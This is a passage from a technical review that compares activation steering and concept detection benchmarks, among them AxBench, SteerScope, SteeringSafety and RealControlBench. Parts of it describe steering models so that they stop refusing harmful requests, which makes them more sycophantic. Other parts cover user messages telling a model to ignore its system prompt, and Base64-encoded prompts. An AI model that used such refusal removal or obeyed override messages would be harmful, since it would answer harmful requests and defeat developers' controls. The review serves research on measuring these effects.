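| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.127 |
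| PCA | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 |

They also tried full fine-tuning, but only on the smaller model and the first 20 concepts, where it averaged 0.676.

The low averages mean that most steered answers scored 0. The lowest score above 0 is 1, which an answer gets if all three ratings are 1, so DiffMean's average of 0.239 implies that at least 76% of its answers scored 0, and the SAE's average implies at least 83%. Raising the steering strength makes the concept more prominent, at least at first, but lowered the instruction rating for every steering tool. With a weak tool, no setting gets the model to both mention the concept and answer the question. ReFT-r1 had the best trade-off, with the highest concept rating at any given instruction rating.

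The results also depend on the model. Prompting and LoReFT tied on Gemma-2-2B, so prompting's higher average comes entirely from the larger model. One likely reason is that prompting relies on the model's ability to work an odd concept into an answer, while fine-tuned models learn from examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote, which helps most when the model is weak.

DiffMean's advantage over SAEs is smaller than it appears from the averages. Wu and colleagues also compared each tool with SAEs concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win. DiffMean won 58.7% of these comparisons, ReFT-r1 won 81.8% and prompting won 94.5%.

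### Did AxBench underrate sparse autoencoders?

SAEs depend on the quality of the labels in a way that the other tools don't. If a label is wrong, DiffMean still gets examples of what the label describes, but the SAE steers with a feature that does something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this is at least part of why SAEs scored badly.

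Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the usual feature labels are the wrong guide to steering, because they describe which texts activate a feature rather than what the feature makes the model write. One feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it a little has no effect, and amplifying it a lot makes the model write "school school school", as if "primary" had just appeared. But amplifying a "hair" feature in a later layer produces a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

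To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues compute an output score:

1. Use the logit lens on the feature's direction to list the 20 words it should promote.
2. Run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified.
3. Find which of the 20 words now ranks highest among the model's predictions. The score is roughly the increase in its probability, so a word that goes from almost 0 to 0.6 gives a score of about 0.6.

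This takes about six seconds per feature and needs no labelled examples. Features with high output scores are mostly in the last third of the network, and few of them also respond to the words they promote. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the SAE scores on Gemma-2-9B to nearly three times AxBench's figure at one layer and more than three times at the other:

| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
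|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original AxBench result | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The second row shows that the filter accounts for only part of the gain. Rerunning the test alone accounts for 29% of it at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. Compared with the rerun, the filter made the score 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31.

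Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because it used different instructions or because LLM judges are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But their way of averaging can by itself raise the scores without any improvement in the answers. AxBench computes a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five answers and then take the harmonic mean. For any set of ratings, their method gives a score at least as high as AxBench's. Suppose two answers mention the concept but ignore the instruction, the other three follow the instruction but omit the concept, and all five are perfectly fluent. Every answer scores 0, so AxBench's average is 0. Under the other method, the average ratings are 0.8, 1.2 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.16. The rerun scores therefore aren't comparable with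 AxBench's figures for ReFT-r1 and LoRA.

The filter also changes which concepts count toward the SAE's average. Each concept belongs to one feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and LoRA still cover all 500. Xenos and colleagues show how misleading a change in the set of concepts can be. They recomputed AxBench scores using only concepts on which every method kept its instruction and fluency ratings above a minimum. Raising that minimum from 1.4 to 1.5 made PCA's improvement over the unsteered model seem to rise from 96% to 119%, because the stricter minimum removed concepts that PCA handled badly.

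The output score is still useful for predicting which SAE features will work, but it doesn't help someone who needs a particular concept whose feature scores poorly.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that are active in posts with a given tag and inactive in the others. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. With these labels, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but remained behind prompting. The method also worked on a layer and on forums they hadn't used for tuning. But they didn't manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with SAEs.

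Arad and colleagues also attribute the improvement to choosing a separate strength for each feature, and incorrectly say that AxBench used one strength for all of them. Wu and colleagues write that they selected the strength "for each method independently for every concept", and Arad and colleagues followed the same procedure in their rerun.

One weakness of AxBench's selection is that the score for each strength is based on only five answers. If a weak tool's best strength gives a usable answer one time in five, all five answers will score 0 about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the selection may pick out a worse strength. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions per feature, which makes this much less likely. But they got scores close to AxBench's when they steered with 100 random features under the features' original labels, so the choice of strength explains little of the gain.

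The choice of concepts probably explains more, because Stack Exchange tags are simpler than the original labels and prompting also scored clearly higher on them. The LoRA score in the comparison comes from the original, harder concepts, so we don't know whether SAEs would match LoRA on the new ones. Part of the gain also comes from selecting features that steer well, since the selected features steered better than random ones even under their old labels.

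Better labels seem to have helped. With the original labels, prompting had a much higher concept rating than SAE steering, but with the new labels this gap mostly closed. If the new concepts were just easier for the judge to recognise, both ratings should have risen and much of the gap remained. The remaining difference in overall score comes mainly from fluency and relevance. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a controlled form of damage to the model, and think it is more useful for research than for products.

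They also found cases where the judge seems to have missed the concept. A model steered towards Spain wrote a code comment in Spanish, and a model steered towards cavalry changed a chicken into a horse. Both got 0 for the concept. A strict reader might agree with the judge, but a tool that makes the model express concepts indirectly will lose points under this judge.

All these tests steer with one SAE feature at a time, although an SAE often splits one concept across several. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) combine many features in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They start with the features whose activity differs most between positive and negative examples, then add features with similar directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. They tested this outside AxBench on three tasks: making text more positive or negative, making it less toxic, and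 settling conflicts between the model's knowledge and its prompt.

On Llama-2-7B, the best of these combinations succeeded on 66.9% of the sentiment tests, compared with 45.0% for CAA and 47.6% for a linear probe's direction. The gains were smaller on Gemma-2-2B, where CAA and the best combination scored about the same on knowledge conflicts (60.3% and 60.1%). These combinations use labelled examples, as CAA does, so the results show that an SAE's dictionary can help clean up a steering vector, but not that SAEs can steer well without labels.

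### Better training raised the scores of simple vectors

The supervised steering vector had the lowest score in the original table, averaging 0.026 across four sets of concepts. Wu, Yu and colleagues, a team that overlaps with AxBench's, later trained the same kind of vector towards the same goal and averaged 0.650 on those sets, higher than the original scores of ReFT-r1 and LoRA.

In the original version, the vector was trained at a strength of 1 and then tested at strengths scaled to its largest readings. Wu, Yu and colleagues instead drew a random strength at each training step, and used 72 runs to search for the best layers, learning rate and other training settings. Their new training objective, RePS, raised the average further, from 0.650 to 0.720, while the earlier BiPO objective averaged only 0.192. Most of the improvement since January 2025 came from the random strengths and the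 search for better settings, and a smaller part came from the new objective.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why a fixed strength of 1 works badly. Suppose activations have 2,500 entries, each typically around 1 in size. A standard random starting vector has entries of about 1/√2,500 = 0.02, so at a strength of 1 it barely changes the activation, and training has to enlarge it about fiftyfold before it has much effect. At a strength of √2,500 = 50, each entry of the scaled vector is about 1 from the start.

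Bao and colleagues therefore start the strength near the square root of the number of entries in the vector and train it together with the direction. The learning rate must grow with this square root for the strength and shrink with it for the direction, so that both keep contributing to the change. After training, the user doesn't have to search for a strength, which in AxBench's procedure means generating 140 answers per concept (14 strengths for each of ten instructions). They also apply the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt, and not to the model's answer. They report that this version scores higher on AxBench than vectors applied to the whole text when both use their training scheme.

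RePS beat prompting on some of the concept sets but not on larger models. Its vector scored 0.756 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where prompting scored 0.698, but it scored lower than prompting at the other three layers. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested 100 concepts on the newer Gemma-3 models, with answers of up to 768 tokens. Prompting scored 1.486 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 1.547 on the 27-billion-parameter model, while the RePS vector scored 1.230 and 1.269. The plain objective scored almost as high as RePS, at 1.219 and 1.228.

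Fine-tuning no longer outperformed steering on these larger models. LoRA trained with RePS scored 0.950 and 0.982, LoReFT scored lower, and a single steering vector scored higher than both. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a more thorough search for settings might improve the fine-tuning results.

Prompting also did better on the reverse task, in which the model has to avoid a concept that the user asks for. It scored 1.258 on the largest model, against the vector's 1.031. But the vector did better when the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Users could more easily get models to ignore these instructions if the models were better at following instructions in general. On 20 rules that a script can check, the largest model scored 0.275 with the prompt and 0.734 with the vector.

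The vector's advantage depended on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the vector scored 0.952 at one layer, well above the prompt's 0.561, but only 0.518 at the other.

### Tools that match or pass prompting

Two tools have scored higher than prompting on both Gemma-2 models: HyperSteer, from Sun and colleagues, and prompt steering replacement (PSR), from Heyman and Vandeputte. Both teams used AxBench's concepts for layer 20:

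| Tool | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Supervised steering vector, original | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Supervised steering vector, random strengths in training | 0.568 | 0.788 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoReFT trained with RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer, concepts seen in training | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Constant vectors at every layer, trained to copy prompting | 0.783 | 1.053 |
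| PSR at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer's leads of 0.011 and 0.016 are too small to be good evidence that it steers better. Each average covers 2,500 answers, so if individual scores typically differ from the average by about 0.8, chance alone shifts each average by around 0.016. Prompting's score also rose by 0.031 and 0.016 when Sun and colleagues switched to another 500 concepts.

On those other concepts, which HyperSteer hadn't seen in training, it scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. This comparison is more relevant because HyperSteer is meant to produce vectors for new instructions without new training. The version that is given only the instruction, not the user's request, scored much lower on new concepts, at 0.373 and 0.633, which suggests that a good vector for a concept depends on the request.

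PSR's lead over prompting on Gemma-2-2B, 0.140, is far too large to be chance. Its lead of 0.045 on Gemma-2-9B is suggestive but not conclusive, especially since Heyman and Vandeputte took the prompting scores from the original AxBench results instead of rerunning the baseline. Like RePS, PSR also has to be trained for every concept, while prompting needs no training. In this test, PSR was trained on a stronger model's answers, so its success on Gemma-2-2B may partly come from having better examples than that model could write when prompted.

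PSR's gate, which varies the steering strength from token to token, mattered less here than in the tests on personality traits. With a single layer and training to match the prompted activations, a constant vector scored 0.903 on Gemma-2-9B and a gated one scored 0.900. The training goal had a larger effect. Matching the activations instead of training on the answers raised the constant vector's score from 0.633 to 0.903 on Gemma-2-9B, but lowered it from 0.504 to 0.311 on the 2-billion-parameter model.

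Heyman and Vandeputte also broke PSR's scores down into the three ratings and found that its advantage over prompting comes from expressing the concept more strongly. On Gemma-2-2B, where the advantage is largest, PSR's answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction than prompted ones. Someone who cares more about a useful answer than a prominent concept could reasonably prefer prompting, despite its lower overall score.

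## What else does steering change, and does it work in realistic tasks?

AxBench's overall score doesn't penalize wrong answers that stay on topic or show whether steering has made a model more biased or more likely to answer harmful requests. Several newer benchmarks measure such side effects or test steering on practical tasks.

### Combining eleven side effects in one number

The broadest of these benchmarks is SteerScope, which comes from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). Its developers compared 19 steering tools, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using AxBench's set of 500 concepts. They use 15 measures. One is AxBench's rating, from 0 to 2, of how clearly an answer expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects:

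- the relevance and fluency of the answers, as GPT-4o-mini rates them
- scores on tests of knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics and instructions that a script can check
- truthfulness, and two measures of social bias
- the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and the share of harmless ones that it refuses

The remaining three cover other languages and the amount and choice of training data.

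To combine the side effects, the developers calculate how much each measure worsened relative to the unsteered model, divide by the measure's range, and average the eleven results. Suppose steering lowers relevance from 1.9 to 1.5 and accuracy on the knowledge test from 0.60 to 0.55, and leaves the other nine measures unchanged. The losses are 0.4/2 = 0.2 and 0.05/1 = 0.05, so the combined side effect is 0.25/11, or about 0.023.

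This average can hide a serious problem. A combined side effect of 0.12 could mean that all eleven measures worsened by 12% of their range, or that four worsened by a third and the rest stayed the same. Improvements count as negative side effects, so a gain on one measure can also cancel a loss on another.

A weakly steered model has few side effects, so comparing tools at one strength each can be misleading. The developers therefore ran most steering tools at 14 strengths and plotted the combined side effect against the concept rating.

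### Stronger effects than prompting cost more

On both models, every steering tool that made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did also had larger combined side effects. This includes prompt steering replacement (PSR) at every layer, which had outscored prompting on AxBench. At the steering strength that scored best on AxBench, PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

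A smaller test with 50 concepts shows what causes some of the side effects. It includes two prompting baselines. In one, a language model writes a prompt for each concept. The other uses a fixed instruction to include the concept even if it makes no sense.

| Change from the unsteered model | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
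| Blunt prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

PSR has a stronger effect than the written prompt but also larger side effects, so the choice between them depends on which matters more. DiffMean has a weaker effect and larger side effects than the written prompt. In general, tools that train their vector had better trade-offs than those that compute it from activations alone.

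Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, so SteerScope's developers also drew a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any other method had both a higher concept rating and a smaller combined side effect than the written prompt. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no method did in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, those figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1%. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore find a steering tool that has a higher concept rating than the prompt and smaller side effects.

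The choice of layer may have put some tools at a disadvantage. All the single-layer tools used layer 20, but the RePS vector had scored higher on AxBench at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. The choice of layer can't explain PSR's result, since PSR acted on every layer.

At low strengths, steering with some tools slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's knowledge score. Reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the improvement depended on the concept and wasn't a general benefit of small disturbances.

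### What adjustable strength is worth

SteerScope's developers argue that steering is useful despite its worse trade-off, because users can increase its strength to get a more pronounced effect than prompting gives. Their results support this on Gemma-2-2B, where neither prompt came close to PSR's concept gain. On Gemma-2-9B, the blunt prompt had a slightly larger gain than PSR, so rewording the prompt could also strengthen the effect, but the blunt prompt lost more than twice as much relevance. Prompts also have no numerical setting that users can raise gradually.

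How much this flexibility costs depends on the task. Bao and colleagues steered models towards 50 concepts while they solved arithmetic word problems. They compared vectors that act on the whole text with vectors that act on only a few tokens of the prompt:

| Correct answers (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
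| Vector on a few prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Vector on the whole text | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

The whole-text vectors almost destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, and the larger models were affected at least as badly. The damage was smaller on multiple-choice knowledge questions, where the same kind of vector lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 74.0% to 54.2%. Arithmetic probably suffered more because the vector disturbs each of the many steps in a written solution, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

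Steering only a few prompt tokens avoids much of this damage, but it steered less well on the two Gemma models. On the arithmetic problems, its AxBench-style scores were 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.66 and 0.64 for the whole-text vectors. The prompts for these problems were about a thousand tokens long, which may be too long for a change to four tokens to have a lasting effect. On Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt-only vector was better at both steering and arithmetic. Prompting had the highest steering score on all three models.

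The vectors did work better than prompting when the user's message told the model to avoid the concept. Bao and colleagues found that such messages overrode prompting most easily and whole-text vectors least easily. However, reducing the strength of whole-text vectors to 80% or 50% didn't remove the trade-off between resisting these messages and preserving the model's other abilities. Prompt-only vectors balanced the two better. Users can therefore adjust the strength to choose a point on the trade-off, but improving the trade-off itself may require changing which tokens the tool steers.

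### Other languages and smaller training sets

Steering towards a concept often works in languages other than the one used to build the vector, but the answers are worse. SteerScope's developers compared English instructions with the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer raised the concept rating by 0.79 in English and 0.80 in the other languages. But relevance fell by 0.72 in the other languages, compared with 0.34 in English, and fluency fell by 0.45, compared with 0.16.

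The developers summarise this as the share of the improvement in AxBench's overall score that remains in the other languages:

| Improvement retained (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 100 | 95 |
| PSR at every layer | 92 | 96 |
| HyperSteer | 57 | 76 |
| RePS vector | 57 | 76 |
| DiffMean | 46 | 88 |

A weak tool can have a high retention percentage. The linear probe retained 123% on Gemma-2-9B, but its improvement in English was only 0.21, compared with 1.03 for the written prompt.

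The tools also differ in how many labelled examples they need. The developers trained them on between 6 and 144 per concept. HyperSteer and DiffMean kept a relatively large share of their full effect with a few examples, while PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. HyperSteer trains one network on all the concepts together, so it probably depends less on the examples for any one of them. DiffMean has little to learn, but even its full effect is small.

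PSR's lead over prompting on AxBench seems to depend on enough data. With 24 examples per concept, PSR improved the overall score by 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger one, compared with 0.79 and 1.06 for the written prompt. The comparison is slightly unfair to PSR because the developers kept the steering strength that had worked best with the full training set. PSR's improvement also varied with the examples chosen, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for a given concept across five random selections on the smaller model.

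### Steering one safety behaviour changes others

Most of AxBench's concepts are topics or kinds of text. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) instead steered three models on safety behaviours and measured the effect on other behaviours. They tried to reduce hallucination, reduce bias and stop the models from refusing harmful requests, which is a form of jailbreaking. They didn't try to increase refusal, because earlier work had shown that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse everything.

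Siu and colleagues compared five tools. Two remove a DiffMean direction by projection or a variant of it, and the others add a CAA, PCA or LAT direction. For each experiment, they calculated two numbers:

- Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. If a model avoids hallucination on 60% of prompts and steering raises this to 70%, the effectiveness is 10/40 = 0.25.
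- Entanglement is the typical size of the changes on all the other tests, which they compute as a root mean square. Changes of +3, −4 and 0 percentage points give √((9 + 16 + 0)/3) = 2.9.

Entanglement counts improvements as well as losses, so a high value shows that steering is imprecise, but not necessarily that it is harmful.

The tools were best at removing refusals. The two projection methods achieved more than half of the possible change on every model except Gemma-2-2B. No tool achieved more than 20% of the possible reduction in bias, and results for hallucination varied widely between models.

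Removing refusals also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations unnecessarily. Social behaviours such as these worsened by up to 76% across all the experiments. Some changes would be hard to predict. For example, steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political views, which tests for hallucination alone would have missed. The shifts were as large as 28% to the left or 25% to the right, and Gemma and Llama moved in opposite directions.

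Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2%. This seems to conflict with the collapse in arithmetic that Bao and colleagues found, but the two teams tested steering under very different conditions. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any setting that moved the model's next-token probabilities too far on ordinary instructions, and their main reasoning tests were multiple-choice. Bao and colleagues used vectors that had to bring an unrelated concept into a long written solution. Reasoning can therefore survive interventions that barely affect ordinary text, though it isn't immune to steering in general.

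Siu and colleagues also tested two ways of changing the balance between effectiveness and entanglement. Keeping settings they would normally discard made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled entanglement. Steering only when the prompt resembled the target kind of prompt worked better. For refusal, this matched the highest effectiveness with entanglement close to the normal level. It did worse for bias, because the bias questions were so similar to ordinary instructions that steering often activated when it shouldn't have.

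The researchers hypothesize that superposition might explain entanglement, since overlapping directions can't change independently. Their experiments compare steering tools with each other but not with prompting, so they can't show whether a prompt with the same aim would have fewer side effects.

### Practical tasks expose large gaps

Cai and colleagues' RealControlBench (October 2026) tests whether steering helps with five kinds of task: following instructions, using tools, solving mathematics problems, reasoning more briefly and recognising unsafe commands. They compared an unsteered model, a prompted one and six steering tools: CAA, PCA, LAT, a linear probe, ITI and, on Gemma only, an SAE. The table gives the percentage of successes on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order:

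| Task | Unsteered | Prompting | Best steering tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 3.2 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 95.6 / 90.9 / 89.9 | 39.3 / 28.0 / 34.0 |
| Choosing whether to use a tool | 32.0 / 25.7 / 38.7 | 40.5 / 41.0 / 65.7 | 42.0 / 29.2 / 46.3 |
| Following up correctly | 13.0 / 2.0 / 20.5 | 24.5 / 20.8 / 45.3 | 18.3 / 4.0 / 26.5 |
| Using tools over several turns | 8.3 / 3.0 / 0.5 | 9.5 / 4.7 / 1.0 | 10.5 / 7.0 / 1.2 |
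| Mathematics | 81.4 / 48.6 / 50.4 | 79.3 / 52.1 / 47.9 | 84.3 / 51.8 / 51.1 |
| Recognising unsafe commands | 37.2 / 34.7 / 33.8 | 46.9 / 51.1 / 48.9 | 48.3 / 46.1 / 51.1 |

The last column flatters steering, because it takes the best tool for each task and model after the fact.

The largest gap is in following instructions. Cai and colleagues built a vector for each of five rules, then steered the model on new questions that didn't mention the rule. To succeed, an answer had to obey the rule, make sense and answer the question.

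Steering with CAA, PCA, LAT or the probe produced lowercase answers 79% to 90% of the time. With the best tool, Qwen kept to one sentence on 71% of questions, but Llama did so on only 29% and Gemma on 13%. Steered models ended with a question at most 15.5% of the time, slightly less often than Qwen did without steering (16%). No tool got any model to write the required closing sentence, "Hope this helps!", although prompting did at least 91.5% of the time.

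A vector that acts equally on every token suits a rule that applies throughout the answer. But the closing sentence has to appear only at the end, and steering strongly enough to produce it there would probably disrupt the text before it. Cai and colleagues also chose the best layer and strength for each rule on the same 200 questions they used for the final scores, so these results, if anything, overstate how well steering works.

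These tests don't include PSR, RePS or HyperSteer, which all do much better than CAA and PCA on AxBench. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, PSR came within four points of prompting on a different set of format instructions. Cai and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against using simple fixed vectors for precise formatting, but we can't conclude much from them about trained and gated vectors.

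Precision may matter in other domains too. Xu and colleagues (2026) built SteerEval to compare control of general and specific behaviour. According to Cai and colleagues, it sets increasingly specific targets for language features, sentiment and personality. A tool that can make a text more cheerful might still fail to make it express cheerfulness in a particular way.

### Where steering matched or beat prompting

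In the tool tests, a model has to call a tool, ask for missing information, or explain that no suitable tool is available. Qwen chose correctly slightly more often with PCA than with prompting (42.0% against 40.5%). But after the user supplied any missing information, the model also had to make the correct call. Counting both steps, PCA succeeded in 16.3% of cases and prompting in 24.5%. One possible reason is that the vector stays on after the first step, so it may keep pushing the model to ask for information it already has.

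Steering did slightly better than prompting in longer conversations, where the model used tools over several turns. Out of 600 conversations per model, the best steering tool succeeded in 63 with Qwen, compared with 57 for prompting, 42 compared with 28 with Llama, and 7 compared with 6 with Gemma. The largest difference was 14 conversations, with Llama, and the steered Llama model still failed 93% of the time.

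The mathematics results are similar. Of 280 problems, Qwen solved 14 more when steered with the linear probe's vector than when prompted, and Gemma solved 9 more, but Llama solved one fewer. Prompting made Qwen and Gemma worse than they were with no intervention, and compared with that baseline, steering helped Qwen solve only 8 more problems and Gemma only 2 more.

Gains on these problems didn't reliably carry over to harder competitions. LAT raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 from 3 to 8 problems out of 30 but didn't help on AMC 2023. With Llama, it raised the AMC score from 10 to 14 out of 40 and lowered the AIME score from 2 to 1. With so few problems, chance could explain much of this.

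Steering was less successful at shortening the reasoning. Prompting Qwen to be brief shortened its solutions by 41.5% and lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 77.0%, while no steering tool shortened them by more than 3.2%. On Llama, the probe's vector shortened solutions by 22.8% but lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting shortened them by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%.

In the safety test, the model reads a record of an agent's work on a computer and decides whether the agent's next command is safe. LAT beat prompting by 1.4 percentage points with Qwen (four more correct answers out of 288) and by 2.3 with Gemma (three more out of 133). Cai and colleagues also searched over layers and strengths using the test commands themselves, which could easily produce a lead of this size.

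Neither prompting nor steering produced a useful safety classifier. Most of the commands were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have been right 65% of the time on Qwen's test set, 86% on Gemma's and 75% on Llama's. This is better than any result in the table, although it would never catch a dangerous command. The models instead mislabelled safe commands as unsafe. On tasks with a harmful goal, Qwen and Gemma labelled every command unsafe under every method, including ones that only listed files.

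### The same vector can push inputs in opposite directions

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) warned early on, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, that a steering vector can work on average and still push the model's behavior the wrong way on some inputs.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It measured the probability that a model gives to the wanted answer in multiple-choice questions. On questions about refusal, steering Llama-2-7B-Chat with a PCA vector lowered this probability only from 0.65 to 0.60 on average, but the changes on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25). Many questions must therefore have shifted strongly towards the wanted answer and many others strongly away from it. CAA was more consistent, with an average gain of 0.12 and a standard deviation of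 about 0.22.

Calculus helps to explain why this happens. If g is the gradient of an output score at a particular activation, meaning how fast the score rises as each entry increases, then adding αv changes the score by approximately

α(g·v).

The vector v is the same for every input, but g varies because the later layers respond differently to different activations. For example, steering along the French direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) with α = 3 raises the French reading by 3 on every input, but its effect on a score for how likely the model is to answer in French depends on g. If g is (1, 1, 0) for one input, g·v is 1.4 and the score rises by about 4.2. If g is (1, −1, 0) for another, g·v is −0.2 and the score falls by about 0.6.

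Cai and colleagues also show that, for a vector of length 1 applied at strength α, the error of this approximation is at most ½Mα², where M measures how sharply the gradient can change nearby. Doubling the strength doubles the predicted effect but quadruples this maximum error. A vector with predictable effects at low strength can therefore become unreliable at high strength, even on the same input.

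The separation check from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* can help a user reject a poor vector in advance, but it doesn't identify the inputs on which a good vector will fail.

### Keeping the strength fixed when the prompt changes

Developers can't search for a new steering strength whenever a user phrases something differently, so Ding and colleagues choose one strength for each tool on separate data and keep it fixed. To pass, a tool must steer well on ordinary questions, preserve the model's scores on general ability tests, and keep working when the prompt changes. The changes include giving the model a role to play, putting the question in a different template, and encoding the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

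In the reported refusal results, CAA and ITI both failed the first test on all four models. That test requires a high enough score, a large enough improvement and consistent effects. CAA preserved general abilities on all four models, while ITI did so on none.

Role-play and new templates had mixed effects. A role prompt reduced CAA's score for avoiding hallucination on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.78 to 0.67, but raised its refusal score on the 13-billion-parameter version from 0.75 to 0.86. Base64 lowered nearly every score to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two answers. Ding and colleagues interpret this as brittle steering, but it could equally mean that these small models can't read Base64, in which case no steering tool could have helped.

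This matters for the verdicts because the third test uses the tool's worst score under any change, as a fraction of its score on ordinary questions. Base64 produced CAA's worst result on every model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA's refusal score fell from 0.77 to 0.51, so it kept 66% and failed. CAA on Gemma-7B was the only one of the eight combinations to pass, keeping 83% as its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. CAA had improved refusal most on Gemma-7B, from 0.42 without steering to 0.58, but this was still its lowest steered score on the four models, so a fall to about 0.5 was a smaller fraction of it.

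## Which tools detect a concept best?

On the two large benchmarks that compare tools as detectors, DiffMean and linear probes detect concepts best, and SAE features do much worse. But it is unclear how much the best tools detect beyond topic and vocabulary, because counting words works nearly as well on one benchmark and on a related test from the other.

### AxBench's detection test

AxBench tests detection on the same concepts, models and layers as steering. Tools that learn from examples get the same 144 training texts per concept. Each tool scores every token of a test text, and these scores are combined into one for the whole text.

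Some of the test texts are hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense. For a concept about banking, a hard negative might describe the bank of a river. Wu and colleagues generated the hard negatives by having GPT-4o-mini list words related to the concept, find those with a second, unrelated meaning, and write texts that use that meaning. The training texts include no hard negatives.

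The table averages the results over the four layers. Wu and colleagues calculated F1 twice, first with about as many positives as negatives, and then with 3,600 extra negatives, which reduced the share of positive texts to about 1%.

| Tool | AUROC | F1, balanced | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
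| Prompted judge | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | – | – |
| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| SAE, default feature | 0.695 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

The top three AUROC scores don't differ significantly. The prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads the text and rates the concept's presence as 0, 1 or 2. It is close behind on AUROC but falls much further behind when positives are rare. One likely reason is that, with only three grades, it can't rank a clear case above a doubtful one that gets the same grade.

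The last column shows what the differences could mean for a monitor. With 36 positives, an F1 of 0.75 could mean catching 27 of them with 9 false alarms, while 0.48 could mean catching 31 with 62 false alarms. The SAE's 0.74 in the balanced test is a poor result, because flagging every text would give an F1 of about 0.67.

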